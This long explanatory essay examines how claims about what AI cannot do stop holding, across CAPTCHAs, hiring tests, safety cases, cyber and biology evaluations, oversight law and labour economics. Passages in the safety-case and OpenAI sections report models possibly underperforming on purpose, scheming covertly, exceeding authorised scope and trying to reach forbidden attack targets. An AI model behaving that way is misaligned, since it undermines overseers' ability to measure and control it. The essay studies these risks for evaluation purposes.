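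- No current program solves that problem, and AI researchers agree that it is hard.

So either the test keeps programs out or somebody has solved a hard AI problem. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win, because a solution would have other uses. But the solver might be a spammer who doesn't want to publish it, and the website might not find out for some time.

They did not expect any test to last. They wrote that nobody can prove a program unable to pass a test that people pass, since the human brain is such a program. They also wrote that many AI researchers expected all the hard problems to be solved eventually. They thought the tests would still be useful to websites. A visitor has to answer within a short time, so a program written next year cannot undo a check that worked today, whereas an encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades. Once programs can pass one kind of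 test, the website can switch to another.

A website can tell people from programs even if people pass its test only slightly more often, because it can repeat the test. A program that passes one time in ten will pass twice in a row only one time in a hundred. But the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two pass rates, so halving the gap means about four times as many rounds. Once the gap has closed, no number of rounds will help.

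Programs caught up with people at reading distorted text long ago. Google reported in 2014 that its own software could read the hardest distorted text in its CAPTCHA service with 99.8 per cent accuracy. In 2023 Andrew Searles and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, had 1,400 people solve the kinds of CAPTCHA that popular websites were using. People were right between 50 and 85 per cent of the time, depending on the kind, while programs in earlier research had scored between 85 and 100 per cent. The comparison is rough because other researchers had tested the programs separately. Making the test stricter would now keep out more people than programs. If a person passes 85 per cent of the time and a program 96 per cent, asking for three right answers in a row lets the person in 61 per cent of the time and the program 88 per cent.

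### A hiring test that kept expiring

Anthropic had a similar problem with a test it gave to job applicants. Hume, who designed the test, describes what happened in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Since early 2024, Anthropic had asked would-be performance engineers, who make software run faster, to speed up a program for a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people took the test, and it led to dozens of hires. Applicants had four hours and could use AI, as they would at work, so the test could distinguish between them only while they could add something to what the AI did.

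By May 2025, more than half the applicants would have scored better by handing the whole task to Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every applicant's four-hour result. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, started a second version of the test there, and cut the time limit to two hours. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any applicant had achieved in two hours.

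Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He did not want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still contributed a great deal to the real work. He also rejected asking applicants to beat the AI by a wide margin, because it worked so fast that they might do best to sit back and watch. He tried another problem from his own work, but Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because many engineers had met similar problems and written about them.

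The third version consists of puzzles in a tiny, peculiar programming language. In January 2026 Hume reported that people could still outdo Opus 4.5 on them and that applicants' scores matched the quality of their past work. But he was sorry that the test no longer resembled the job, as he had wanted. The best human solution to the original problem, with no time limit, was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced. An employer can't easily use that advantage, because few applicants will spend a week on a test. Hume wondered how long the puzzles would last, and Anthropic has since released several newer models.

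### Looking for the mistakes in a picture

The insurance office also receives photographs of damaged cars, and a clerk may have learned to spot generated ones by their mistakes. Tips for spotting fakes go out of date quickly. In 2018, Siwei Lyu and colleagues at the University at Albany noticed that people in faked videos hardly ever blinked, and fakes that blinked appeared soon afterwards. In early 2023, newspapers were telling readers to count the fingers in images, just as image generators were getting better at drawing hands.

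An obvious mistake is still good evidence that a picture is fake, but the absence of one becomes weaker evidence that it is real as generators improve. Suppose that half of the suspicious photographs reaching the office are generated, and that real ones never contain such mistakes. If 80 per cent of the generated pictures have a visible mistake, a picture without one has a 17 per cent chance of being generated. If generators improve until only 5 per cent of their pictures have one, that chance rises to 49 per cent, and the clerk learns almost nothing from finding no mistake. She may also trust the picture more than if nobody had taught her to check. Unlike Hume, she has no regular way of finding out that her test has stopped working.

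### The inability argument

Some AI developers argue that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. This is called an inability argument. It is one form of safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

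Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds:

| Argument | Claim |
|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
| Control | It could not do so given measures such as monitoring |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe |

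Inability is the simplest safety argument because it doesn't depend on safeguards or on how the AI tends to behave. It should hold even if someone copied the model onto an unmonitored server and removed every restriction.

It would be dangerous to test directly whether a model can help to cause a catastrophe, so testers give it proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that it should be able to do if it has the dangerous ability. In the account by Clymer and colleagues, the developer then has to defend five claims:

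- The testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause the harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out any of those plans.
- The model fails them even after extra training on how to do them.
- That training would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
- The model will go on failing throughout the deployment window, the period for which the developer wants to use it.

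The claim about the deployment window is a forecast, like the insurance manager's assumption about the next three years. The other claims are about the model on the day of the test. They are also hard to establish, partly because a model that fails may have passed with a better prompt.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example safety case for cyberattacks. One danger it considers is that AI might let someone with general technical skills but no security expertise find and exploit weaknesses in national infrastructure as well as an apprentice in the field could. Testers use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, as a proxy for these attacks. They first measure how people at each skill level do with only internet search. If the non-expert with AI, or the AI alone, stays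 below the apprentice's score, the developer can claim that this danger is absent. Developers should begin with the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help much with harder ones.

Goemans and colleagues also list ways such a case could fail. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose test tasks that the model does badly. A foreign intelligence service may have better training data than the testers do. A future model might underperform on purpose. The template treats each claim as true once there is evidence for it, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions should assign probabilities instead. If a case needs five independent claims and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 77 per cent. If any of them is false, the case no longer shows that the model is safe, though the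 model may still be.

### The margin, and what uses it up

Because of these doubts, developers try to show that a model is far from dangerous. Clymer and colleagues call this distance a margin of safety and suggest measuring it by testing models on easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even the easy versions has a wide margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the pass mark low so that a modest improvement after release would not matter.

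A developer planning its next models also needs to know how long the margin will last. If ability has to grow by a factor F before it becomes dangerous, and doubles every d months, the margin lasts d × log₂F months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates d for cyberattacks from the length of the tasks models can complete unaided, a version of the time horizon. Suppose the dangerous tasks are four times as long as those today's models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a November 2025 estimate that the length doubled every eight months, which would have made the margin 16 months. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which makes the margin just over nine months. It then tested two more models, and both did much better than either trend predicted.

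A model can also become more capable after its release. Clymer and colleagues warn about improvements to scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a problem in steps, because such improvements have produced large gains in the past. Users may train the model further. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also warns that abilities that nobody specified can emerge through training or added software.

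Hume's results show how much more a tester can get from the same model with more time and better software. He scored solutions by the number of steps the simulated chip needed, so lower was better. Opus 4.5 needed 1,790 steps after an ordinary session, 1,579 after two hours in Anthropic's testing software, 1,487 after eleven and a half hours, and 1,363 after many hours in an improved version of that software. A tester who concluded from the first result that the model could not get below 1,500 would have been wrong.

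A website can replace a CAPTCHA that fails, but a developer whose inability argument fails may have to withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues want the safety case to include procedures for revising it and for taking the model offline quickly, though they admit that developers have strong reasons not to take a model offline. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer cannot take those copies offline. The argument for such a model therefore has to account for every tool and training method that anyone might apply to it for as long as copies exist.

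### An outside review of one argument

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually detailed argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled people to cause such harm, and tests on proxy tasks suggested that Gemini did not have both.

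Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the company for publishing its argument and tests, but could not tell whether it had used the case to decide whether to release the model. The company also had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident. Vague terms seem to be a common problem, since *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports similar trouble with the wording of an argument about cyberattacks.

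The reviewers objected mainly to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth, and both show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks. But both were accidents, so they don't show that an employee or a model could do the same deliberately without being caught, and the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold. Still, DeepMind may have assumed too readily, as people once did about chess, that a result requires a particular ability.

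The reviewers also asked how long the case would remain valid. Situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth make a model more useful, so the company was working to build some of the abilities that the case relied on the model lacking. The reviewers wanted the case to include what observed behaviour would show that it no longer held, which seems a reasonable request of anyone whose product plans conflict with their safety argument.

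### OpenAI's cyber ratings

Twice between November 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI could no longer argue that its models were safe because they were unable to carry out certain cyberattacks. The company rates its models under its Preparedness Framework. A model rated High in cybersecurity removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A model rated Critical can, among other things, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.

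| Date | Model | OpenAI's rating in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | "Cannot rule out" Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |

OpenAI expected the first change. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* predicted that models would reach the High level "in the near future". Its *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* again placed the new model below that level.

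OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test, covering difficult security puzzles, consistency in attacking web applications, and complete operations in a simulated network. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one, and OpenAI took this, with other evidence, as grounds for rating them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI did not claim this proved the model had reached High, because the tests left out much of what makes real attacks difficult, such as active defenders. But it could no longer cite a failed test as evidence that the model was below High, so it applied the stricter safeguards.

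GPT-5.3-Codex differed only slightly from its predecessor on at least two of the tests. It did no better on the puzzles, and it succeeded on the web applications 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for its predecessor, a difference of about three attempts in 102. The ability may have been growing steadily for months, even though the rating had to change all at once.

Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. It had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), after experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and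 operating system and build working attacks on them.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, but its safety argument now relied on training the model to refuse harmful requests, limiting who could use its most advanced abilities, and monitoring what the model did. Of the four kinds of argument, the company had replaced an argument from inability with arguments from control and trustworthiness. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

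These arguments can also stop holding. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but within a month it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because that model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Such arguments are also harder for outsiders to check, because a refusal rate depends on how hard somebody has tried to trick the model, whereas anyone with a copy of the puzzles can see whether a model solves them.

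*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that early safety cases would rely on models' inability to cause harm, but that later ones could not if abilities kept growing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) concluded that developers should test a model's refusals even while it is still too weak to be dangerous. Otherwise, they won't learn how well their safeguards work until they already need them.

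### The simulated company network

OpenAI rates its own models, but AISI's tests show a similar trend. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, taking over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

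With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The step counts are more informative because they show that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. It would have scored zero if AISI had recorded only whether a model finished.

The scores also depend partly on how much computing power the models get. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models work with, and results were still improving at that limit. A claim that a model "cannot finish the attack" therefore has to include how much computing power the model had.

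The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. A model that succeeds there could probably take over a poorly protected network, but the test doesn't show how it would do against a good security team. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites sceptics who note that GPT-5.5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but only weak evidence that the model couldn't cause serious harm, because OpenAI had been adding safeguards with each release since February and these may have prevented it.

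### The biology trial

The best evidence that a high score can overstate a danger comes from biology. Language models had been outscoring experts on written questions about laboratory work, which raised the fear that they could guide a beginner through dangerous experiments. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and know-how that people rarely write down, and a written test doesn't measure either.

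Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned about half to use mid-2025 AI models, while the others had only the internet, and asked everyone to attempt a series of tasks that stood in for the practical skills of virology. Of the people with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The difference was far from statistically significant.

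This is strong evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist. It also shows why developers should not treat an exam score as a measure of danger. When OpenAI was preparing for a High rating in biology in June 2025, it was relying largely on written tests. Results also vary between written tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's models beat the median expert on a set of virology questions but did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory procedures.

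The trial cannot rule out a smaller effect, though. The percentages represent only four people in one group and five in the other. Even if AI had doubled the rate of completion, a trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect it. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results, and their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial also provides little evidence about what AI could do for a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills that the beginners lacked.

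Anyone applying the result to later models would have to argue that the beginners lacked something better models cannot supply. That may be partly true, because clearer instructions will not make anyone better with their hands. But the trial did not separate lack of manual skill from other possible causes of failure, such as asking poor questions or following bad advice. If those caused some of the failures, a newer model could improve the results even with equally skilled beginners.

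Trials like this are the strongest test of an inability argument, but also the slowest. Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, when the models they had tested were already at least one generation old. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

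## Which human roles do not depend on machines falling short?

In June 2026 the Associated Press published a list of five skills that workplace experts said people have and AI lacks: empathy, building relationships, critical thinking, having a conscience and making judgement calls. The Los Angeles Times ran it as *Five human skills AI still can’t match*. Maria Flynn, who runs a workforce non-profit called Jobs for the Future, described such skills as "durable", meaning they keep their value as technology changes. Some other experts were less sure. Colleen Adler of the consulting firm Gartner said that AI's tone did not yet mimic human connection, but that this could change. Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School limited one of his claims to "this generation of AI".

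But some of their reasons don't depend on what AI can do. Iansiti remembered a nurse who had cared for him in hospital and said he would not have let a robot do the same. He might feel that way even about a robot that did everything she did.

| Skill | Claim about ability | Claim about what people want or require |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | People are better at reading body language and unspoken meaning | A patient wants a human nurse |
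| Relationships | AI does not yet mimic human connection | A customer trusts the salesperson she has bought from for ten years |
| Critical thinking | Someone who knows the subject notices when AI is wrong | None given |
| Conscience | AI can only imitate a conscience | People may want someone with a body and emotions to decide on lethal force |
| Judgement calls | People do better in ambiguous situations | A firm wants to differ from rivals that use the same AI |

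The claims about ability are machine limits with no date or standard, much like "the software cannot judge". The claims about what people want could all survive a better machine, though people can change their minds. (The claim about rivals is weaker than it looks, because a firm could also ask its AI for an unusual strategy.)

Economists also sometimes combine the two kinds of claim. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) splits American jobs into about 99,000 small tasks and uses language models to judge whether people keep an advantage in each task because it needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit judgment. A robot might one day be physically present, but a machine can gain legal authority only if the law changes.

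In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) tries to show that one limit on AI's ability is permanent. AI learns from records, and Wong argues that no record contains what a teacher senses when a pupil stops taking anything in, so more computing power cannot supply it. Wong concludes that tasks requiring such first-hand experience will always belong to people, and that pay for them will rise as AI makes other work cheaper.

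However, Wong's mathematical model assumes that AI has no first-hand experience to draw on and that some tasks are impossible without it. A machine might do those tasks with other information, such as video of many lessons and the pupils' later results. Wong's measure of relational work also includes persuasion, at which AI has already beaten expert debaters in text. Wong cites the Boston Consulting Group experiment as evidence, but its consultants worked from documents that a language model can read.

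### Three grounds for human participation

In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) ask why people might still take part in work if AI had no important weaknesses. They give three possible reasons and judge which would last.

| Ground | Depends on what AI can do? | Depends on people valuing participation? | Persists as AI improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Yes | No | No, unless some AI weaknesses or useful differences remain |
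| The value of taking part | No | Yes | Yes, if people continue to value it |
| Goals that form through the work | No | No | Yes |

Fourati and colleagues illustrate complementarity with a company developing a new food. An AI system suggests promising combinations of ingredients, and people taste the results. They do not expect this division of work to last indefinitely, since an AI might learn to predict how food tastes without a tongue. The insurance clerk who can phone a garage is in the same position as the tasters.

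People can also value taking part for its own sake. A student works through a proof to learn, and getting a perfect proof from a machine does not replace that learning. Fourati and colleagues also include accountability in this category. For example, a physician may have to approve an AI's recommended treatment because she remains responsible for the patient.

They put most weight on goals that form through the work. Suppose someone asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop. After seeing several, she realises that she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. The AI may have drawn exactly what she asked for, but she had not yet settled what she wanted. In the usual account of such a task, the goal stays fixed while the pictures improve. Fourati and colleagues instead write

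G(t+1) = Φ(H(t))

where G(t+1) is the person's goal at the next step, H(t) is everything she and the AI have proposed and said so far, and Φ is the process that turns this history into a new goal. If Φ matters, nobody can work out her final goal from her first request alone.

Fourati and colleagues accept that a better AI could guess the goal of someone who has a settled preference and merely lacks the words for it. They think guessing is not enough when seeing the alternatives changes what the person counts as success. Even if a more powerful AI predicted that change and drew the neighbourhood café immediately, they argue, she might reject the picture because she had not made the comparisons that would have led her to like it. They also argue that small errors in predicting her reactions would add up. For example, an AI that predicts each step correctly 90 per cent of the time has only a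 35 per cent chance of getting ten steps in a row right.

But the AI does not need to get every step right to produce a café she likes, because many different conversations might have led to one. It could also show her the café with a good explanation of why it suits her better than what she asked for. Fourati and colleagues say that the explanation would then be part of how her goal formed, so she would still have participated, but her participation would have been "compressed into a single persuasive exchange".

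This defends the theory but leaves her with very little to do. If reading one message and agreeing to it counts as participation, people could participate in almost everything with almost no work. The AI may also have talked her into the café. To guard against this, Fourati and colleagues want people to be able to inspect and reverse an AI's influence on their goals. But it would be hard to tell whether a very persuasive system had discovered a goal she already had or given her a new one.

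The coffee-shop example supports a lasting role for the customer, but the case it makes for a professional illustrator is much weaker. Somebody has to decide what the customer wants, and that may always involve her, but she could work it out with an AI just as well as with an illustrator. In the insurance office, the policy mostly settles what a correct letter is, so clerks cannot count on being needed to decide what is wanted. The manager has a stronger claim to that role when she is deciding what kind of service the office should offer.

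Fourati and colleagues suggest testing the theory by showing different proposals to people who start with similar requests and seeing whether they end up with different goals. Such differences would support the theory, though people also change their minds for other reasons.

### The right to decide and the ability to decide well

The law can give people a role whether or not they do it better than a machine. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone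 acts on it. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing life and health insurance, but not deciding car insurance claims.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, criticised this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies mostly assumed people could do this well, but the evidence he collected suggested that they often cannot. People follow bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong or unfair. Green argued that such policies can make matters worse by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto the people checking it. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

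Article 14 addresses part of this criticism by mentioning over-reliance. But knowing about a bias does not necessarily prevent it, and reviewers may lose the skill to judge cases if they no longer handle any themselves. Green's proposal is also limited, because tests of oversight on one version of a system may not apply to the next.

Much of the difficulty comes from confusing the right to decide with the ability to decide better. A patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon recommends without having to prove that she knows more about surgery, because it is her body. Her right would be just as strong if the recommendation came from an AI that was never wrong. Voters and elected councils have a similar claim to choose between policies, since they have to live with the results.

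A clerk who checks letters for mistakes has no claim of this kind. Her job is to improve the letters, so it loses its purpose if she introduces more mistakes than she removes. A legislature can still require the check, but it would need a reason other than accuracy. Article 14 gives overseers the power to override a system, but its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Whether an override reduces those risks depends on the overseer's ability.

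Accountability often requires fewer people than it seems to. Someone whose insurance claim is refused needs a person who can explain the refusal, reconsider it and pay her if it was wrong. The insurer can owe her the money whether a clerk or a program wrote the refusal letter, and one manager could answer for thousands of letters. If the insurer instead has a clerk sign each letter without time to read it, the claimant is no safer, and the clerk may take the blame for a decision she did not really make.

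### Keeping work when AI is better at everything

People can also keep work for an economic reason. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained why two countries can gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. The same reasoning applies to a clerk and a program that does both parts of her job better than she does, if the office has only a limited amount of the program's time.

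| | Claims judged per hour | Letters written per hour | Claims given up for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Software | 40 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose each case needs one judgment and one letter, the quality is the same whoever does the work, and the office can get only nine hours of software time a day. The software alone can finish 120 cases. If the clerk spends her eight-hour day judging claims, they can finish 128. If she writes letters instead, they can finish 152, because each letter she writes frees software time, and the software judges claims very quickly. She has a comparative advantage in letters, which means she gives up fewer judgments than the software does to write one. The manager's original arrangement, in which the software wrote letters and the clerks judged claims, is now the wrong way round.

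So the clerk still has useful work even though the software is faster at everything. But we can infer very little about her pay from this. She writes 48 letters a day, which would take the software 2.4 hours. If the office could rent more software time at £50 an hour, it would have no reason to pay her more than £120 a day. If the price fell to £5 an hour, that limit would fall to £12. She would write as many letters as before and have the same comparative advantage, but she could not live on the wage.

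In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the technology to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He shows that people can still earn wages, but no more than the value of the computing power needed to reproduce their work. He allows that people might always do some work, such as hospitality or live performance, if the economy can grow without more of it. Wages for that work have the same ceiling, because firms would automate it if they had to pay more.

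Labour's share of national income therefore falls towards zero. If reproducing everyone's work would take 10 units of computing power and the economy has another 10 units, workers earn at most half of all income. If the economy has another 990, they earn at most 1 per cent.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that the effect of automation on wages depends on how complex human work is. It treats work as a collection of small tasks and supposes that machines can do more complex ones each year. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If there is a most complex task and machines become able to do it, wages collapse to what machines would earn for the same work. Wages can also fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds up capital.

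Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages, arguing that total wages will be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to and earn their old wages. But people in some occupations could still lose a great deal, even if total wages didn't fall. The argument also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo accepts that his argument would then fail, although he expects AI to help increase the supply of such resources. When Korinek and Suh added fixed resources such as minerals to their model, the outlook for wages got worse.

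*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model so that physical tasks cost more to automate than mental ones, and finds that labour can then keep a share of income however much computing power grows. This result depends on robots remaining expensive, so it still relies on a limit of machines.

These models describe economies very different from today's. Dominski and colleagues found that between early 2023 and mid-2026, American occupations in which AI became able to do more of the work did not lose jobs overall, compared with other occupations. However, the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8 per cent for each standard deviation of extra exposure to AI, mostly in office and customer service jobs. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in those occupations, which suggests that employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing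 them. Dominski and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. If it did, a role can survive for the people already in it while becoming much harder for anyone else to enter.

### Do people want a person when the quality is equal?

Korinek and Suh allow one exception to the collapse in wages. Society might reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and show that wages could keep growing if there were enough of them. Their number would depend largely on how strongly people prefer to have a human in these jobs and whether that preference lasts.

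Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automation in about 30 per cent of occupations today, and in 58 per cent if AI became better and cheaper than a person. Respondents therefore dropped about two-fifths of their objections when they imagined better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley's abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), distinguishes concerns about performance, which fade as technology improves, from objections of principle, which do not. The remaining objections may be more durable, but the survey recorded what people said rather than what they would choose or pay for.

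Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with real money in *Creative destruction*. Participants designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. An AI working alone made other games, but it had only one attempt and could not test the result. Buyers then stated how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play one of these games instead of a basic version for at least a minute.

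In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Games by 180 creative professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also sold for less than the AI's. Before they saw the AI's ideas, amateurs had predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more. The AI's games may have sold for more partly because the AI had more ideas, since its instructions averaged 235 words a game and the professionals' averaged 89.

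Conlon and Schwardmann also told some buyers who had designed each game. Across their studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who did not know and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. But an AI had written the code for every game, so the experiment tested only whether buyers wanted a person to direct the work. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that their results may not apply to books or music by famous artists. Someone who has followed a singer for years may care more about who wrote a song than buyers care about who designed a one-minute game.

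The evidence on pictures is different. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, cite many experiments in which people rated the same work lower after being told that AI had made it. They also analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were human-made. The median score was 60 per cent, a little better than guessing. People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent of favourites were AI-made, and many of the people who chose one believed that a person had made it.

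People named their favourites after judging all the pictures, so some may have chosen only from those they already thought were human-made. Still, people who value human work often cannot recognise it by looking. Their preference can protect an artist's income only if they can find out who made a picture and trust that information.

People seem to care more about who is responding when they want comfort. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies whose main finding is its title. In an experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, participants generally rated AI replies as more supportive than people's. The AI's advantage disappeared when participants believed an AI had replied, but when the replies were accurately labeled, they felt equally heard by both.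 In another experiment, people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes whether they thought they were talking to a person or an AI.

Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people welcome an algorithm's advice on some questions but resist it on matters they consider subjective, and that they quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. If mistakes are why people reject algorithms, they would reject a more accurate AI less often.

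It is harder to say whether any of these preferences will last. Attitudes may soften as people get used to AI, but most of these studies measured reactions only once, and nobody seems to have followed the same people for years. People who prefer a human when quality is equal may also choose AI when it is better. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch, and most presumably would not.

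Cost also matters. A claimant who has just been in a serious crash may want to talk to a person, and Klarna started recruiting people again so that its customers always could. But if a call with a clerk costs the insurer £15 more than a call with the software, and claimants would pay only £5 more, the insurer has little commercial reason to offer clerks to everybody. It might keep a few for the worst cases, but far fewer than it now employs to check every letter.

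## How can one plan when it is unknown which limit will fall next?

An insurer that keeps a few clerks for its worst cases still has to decide how many to keep and for how long, without knowing what next year's software will do. American army planners had a similar problem around 1990, when they had to describe how the army would fight 25 to 30 years later. Their usual method of extending current trends was little help as the Soviet Union fell apart. Researchers at RAND suggested starting with the assumptions in the existing plans, which the planners could identify. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the resulting method in five steps.

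### Assumption-based planning

Planners first write down what has to be true for the plan to work, and mark the assumptions whose failure would force them to change it. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), calls these load-bearing. Unstated assumptions tend to do the most damage. Someone who books a seafood restaurant for a first date is relying on the other person being free that evening, and may not notice that he is also relying on her liking fish. The RAND researchers found 23 assumptions behind the army's plan, eight of them unstated, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would keep working against future enemies.

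An assumption is **vulnerable** if something plausible could make it false before the plan ends. Dewar and colleagues stress that planners should ask what could happen, because people who ask what will happen tend to settle on one best guess. To avoid this, Dewar's team had 16 people imagine waking after 30 years of sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before saying what the army should do in it. Their questions showed which changes they considered possible and important.

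Planners can choose signposts in advance. A signpost is an observation that shows an assumption is failing, and it has to be hard to misread. A single United Nations peacekeeping mission, for example, would not show that the UN had replaced the United States as the world's policeman.

Planners define **shaping actions**, which are attempts to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if they would welcome that. Phoning the restaurant to reserve a table is a shaping action.

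**Hedging actions** prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. If the car has been unreliable, the diner can ask a neighbour today whether he could borrow hers on Friday. Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedges by imagining, in some detail, a world in which the assumption has already failed.

Nobody can take every precaution at once, so Dewar and colleagues add a test of timing. An action can wait if a signpost will give enough warning to carry it out, or if, even without warning, the organisation could act quickly enough after the assumption fails. Otherwise the planners should consider acting now.

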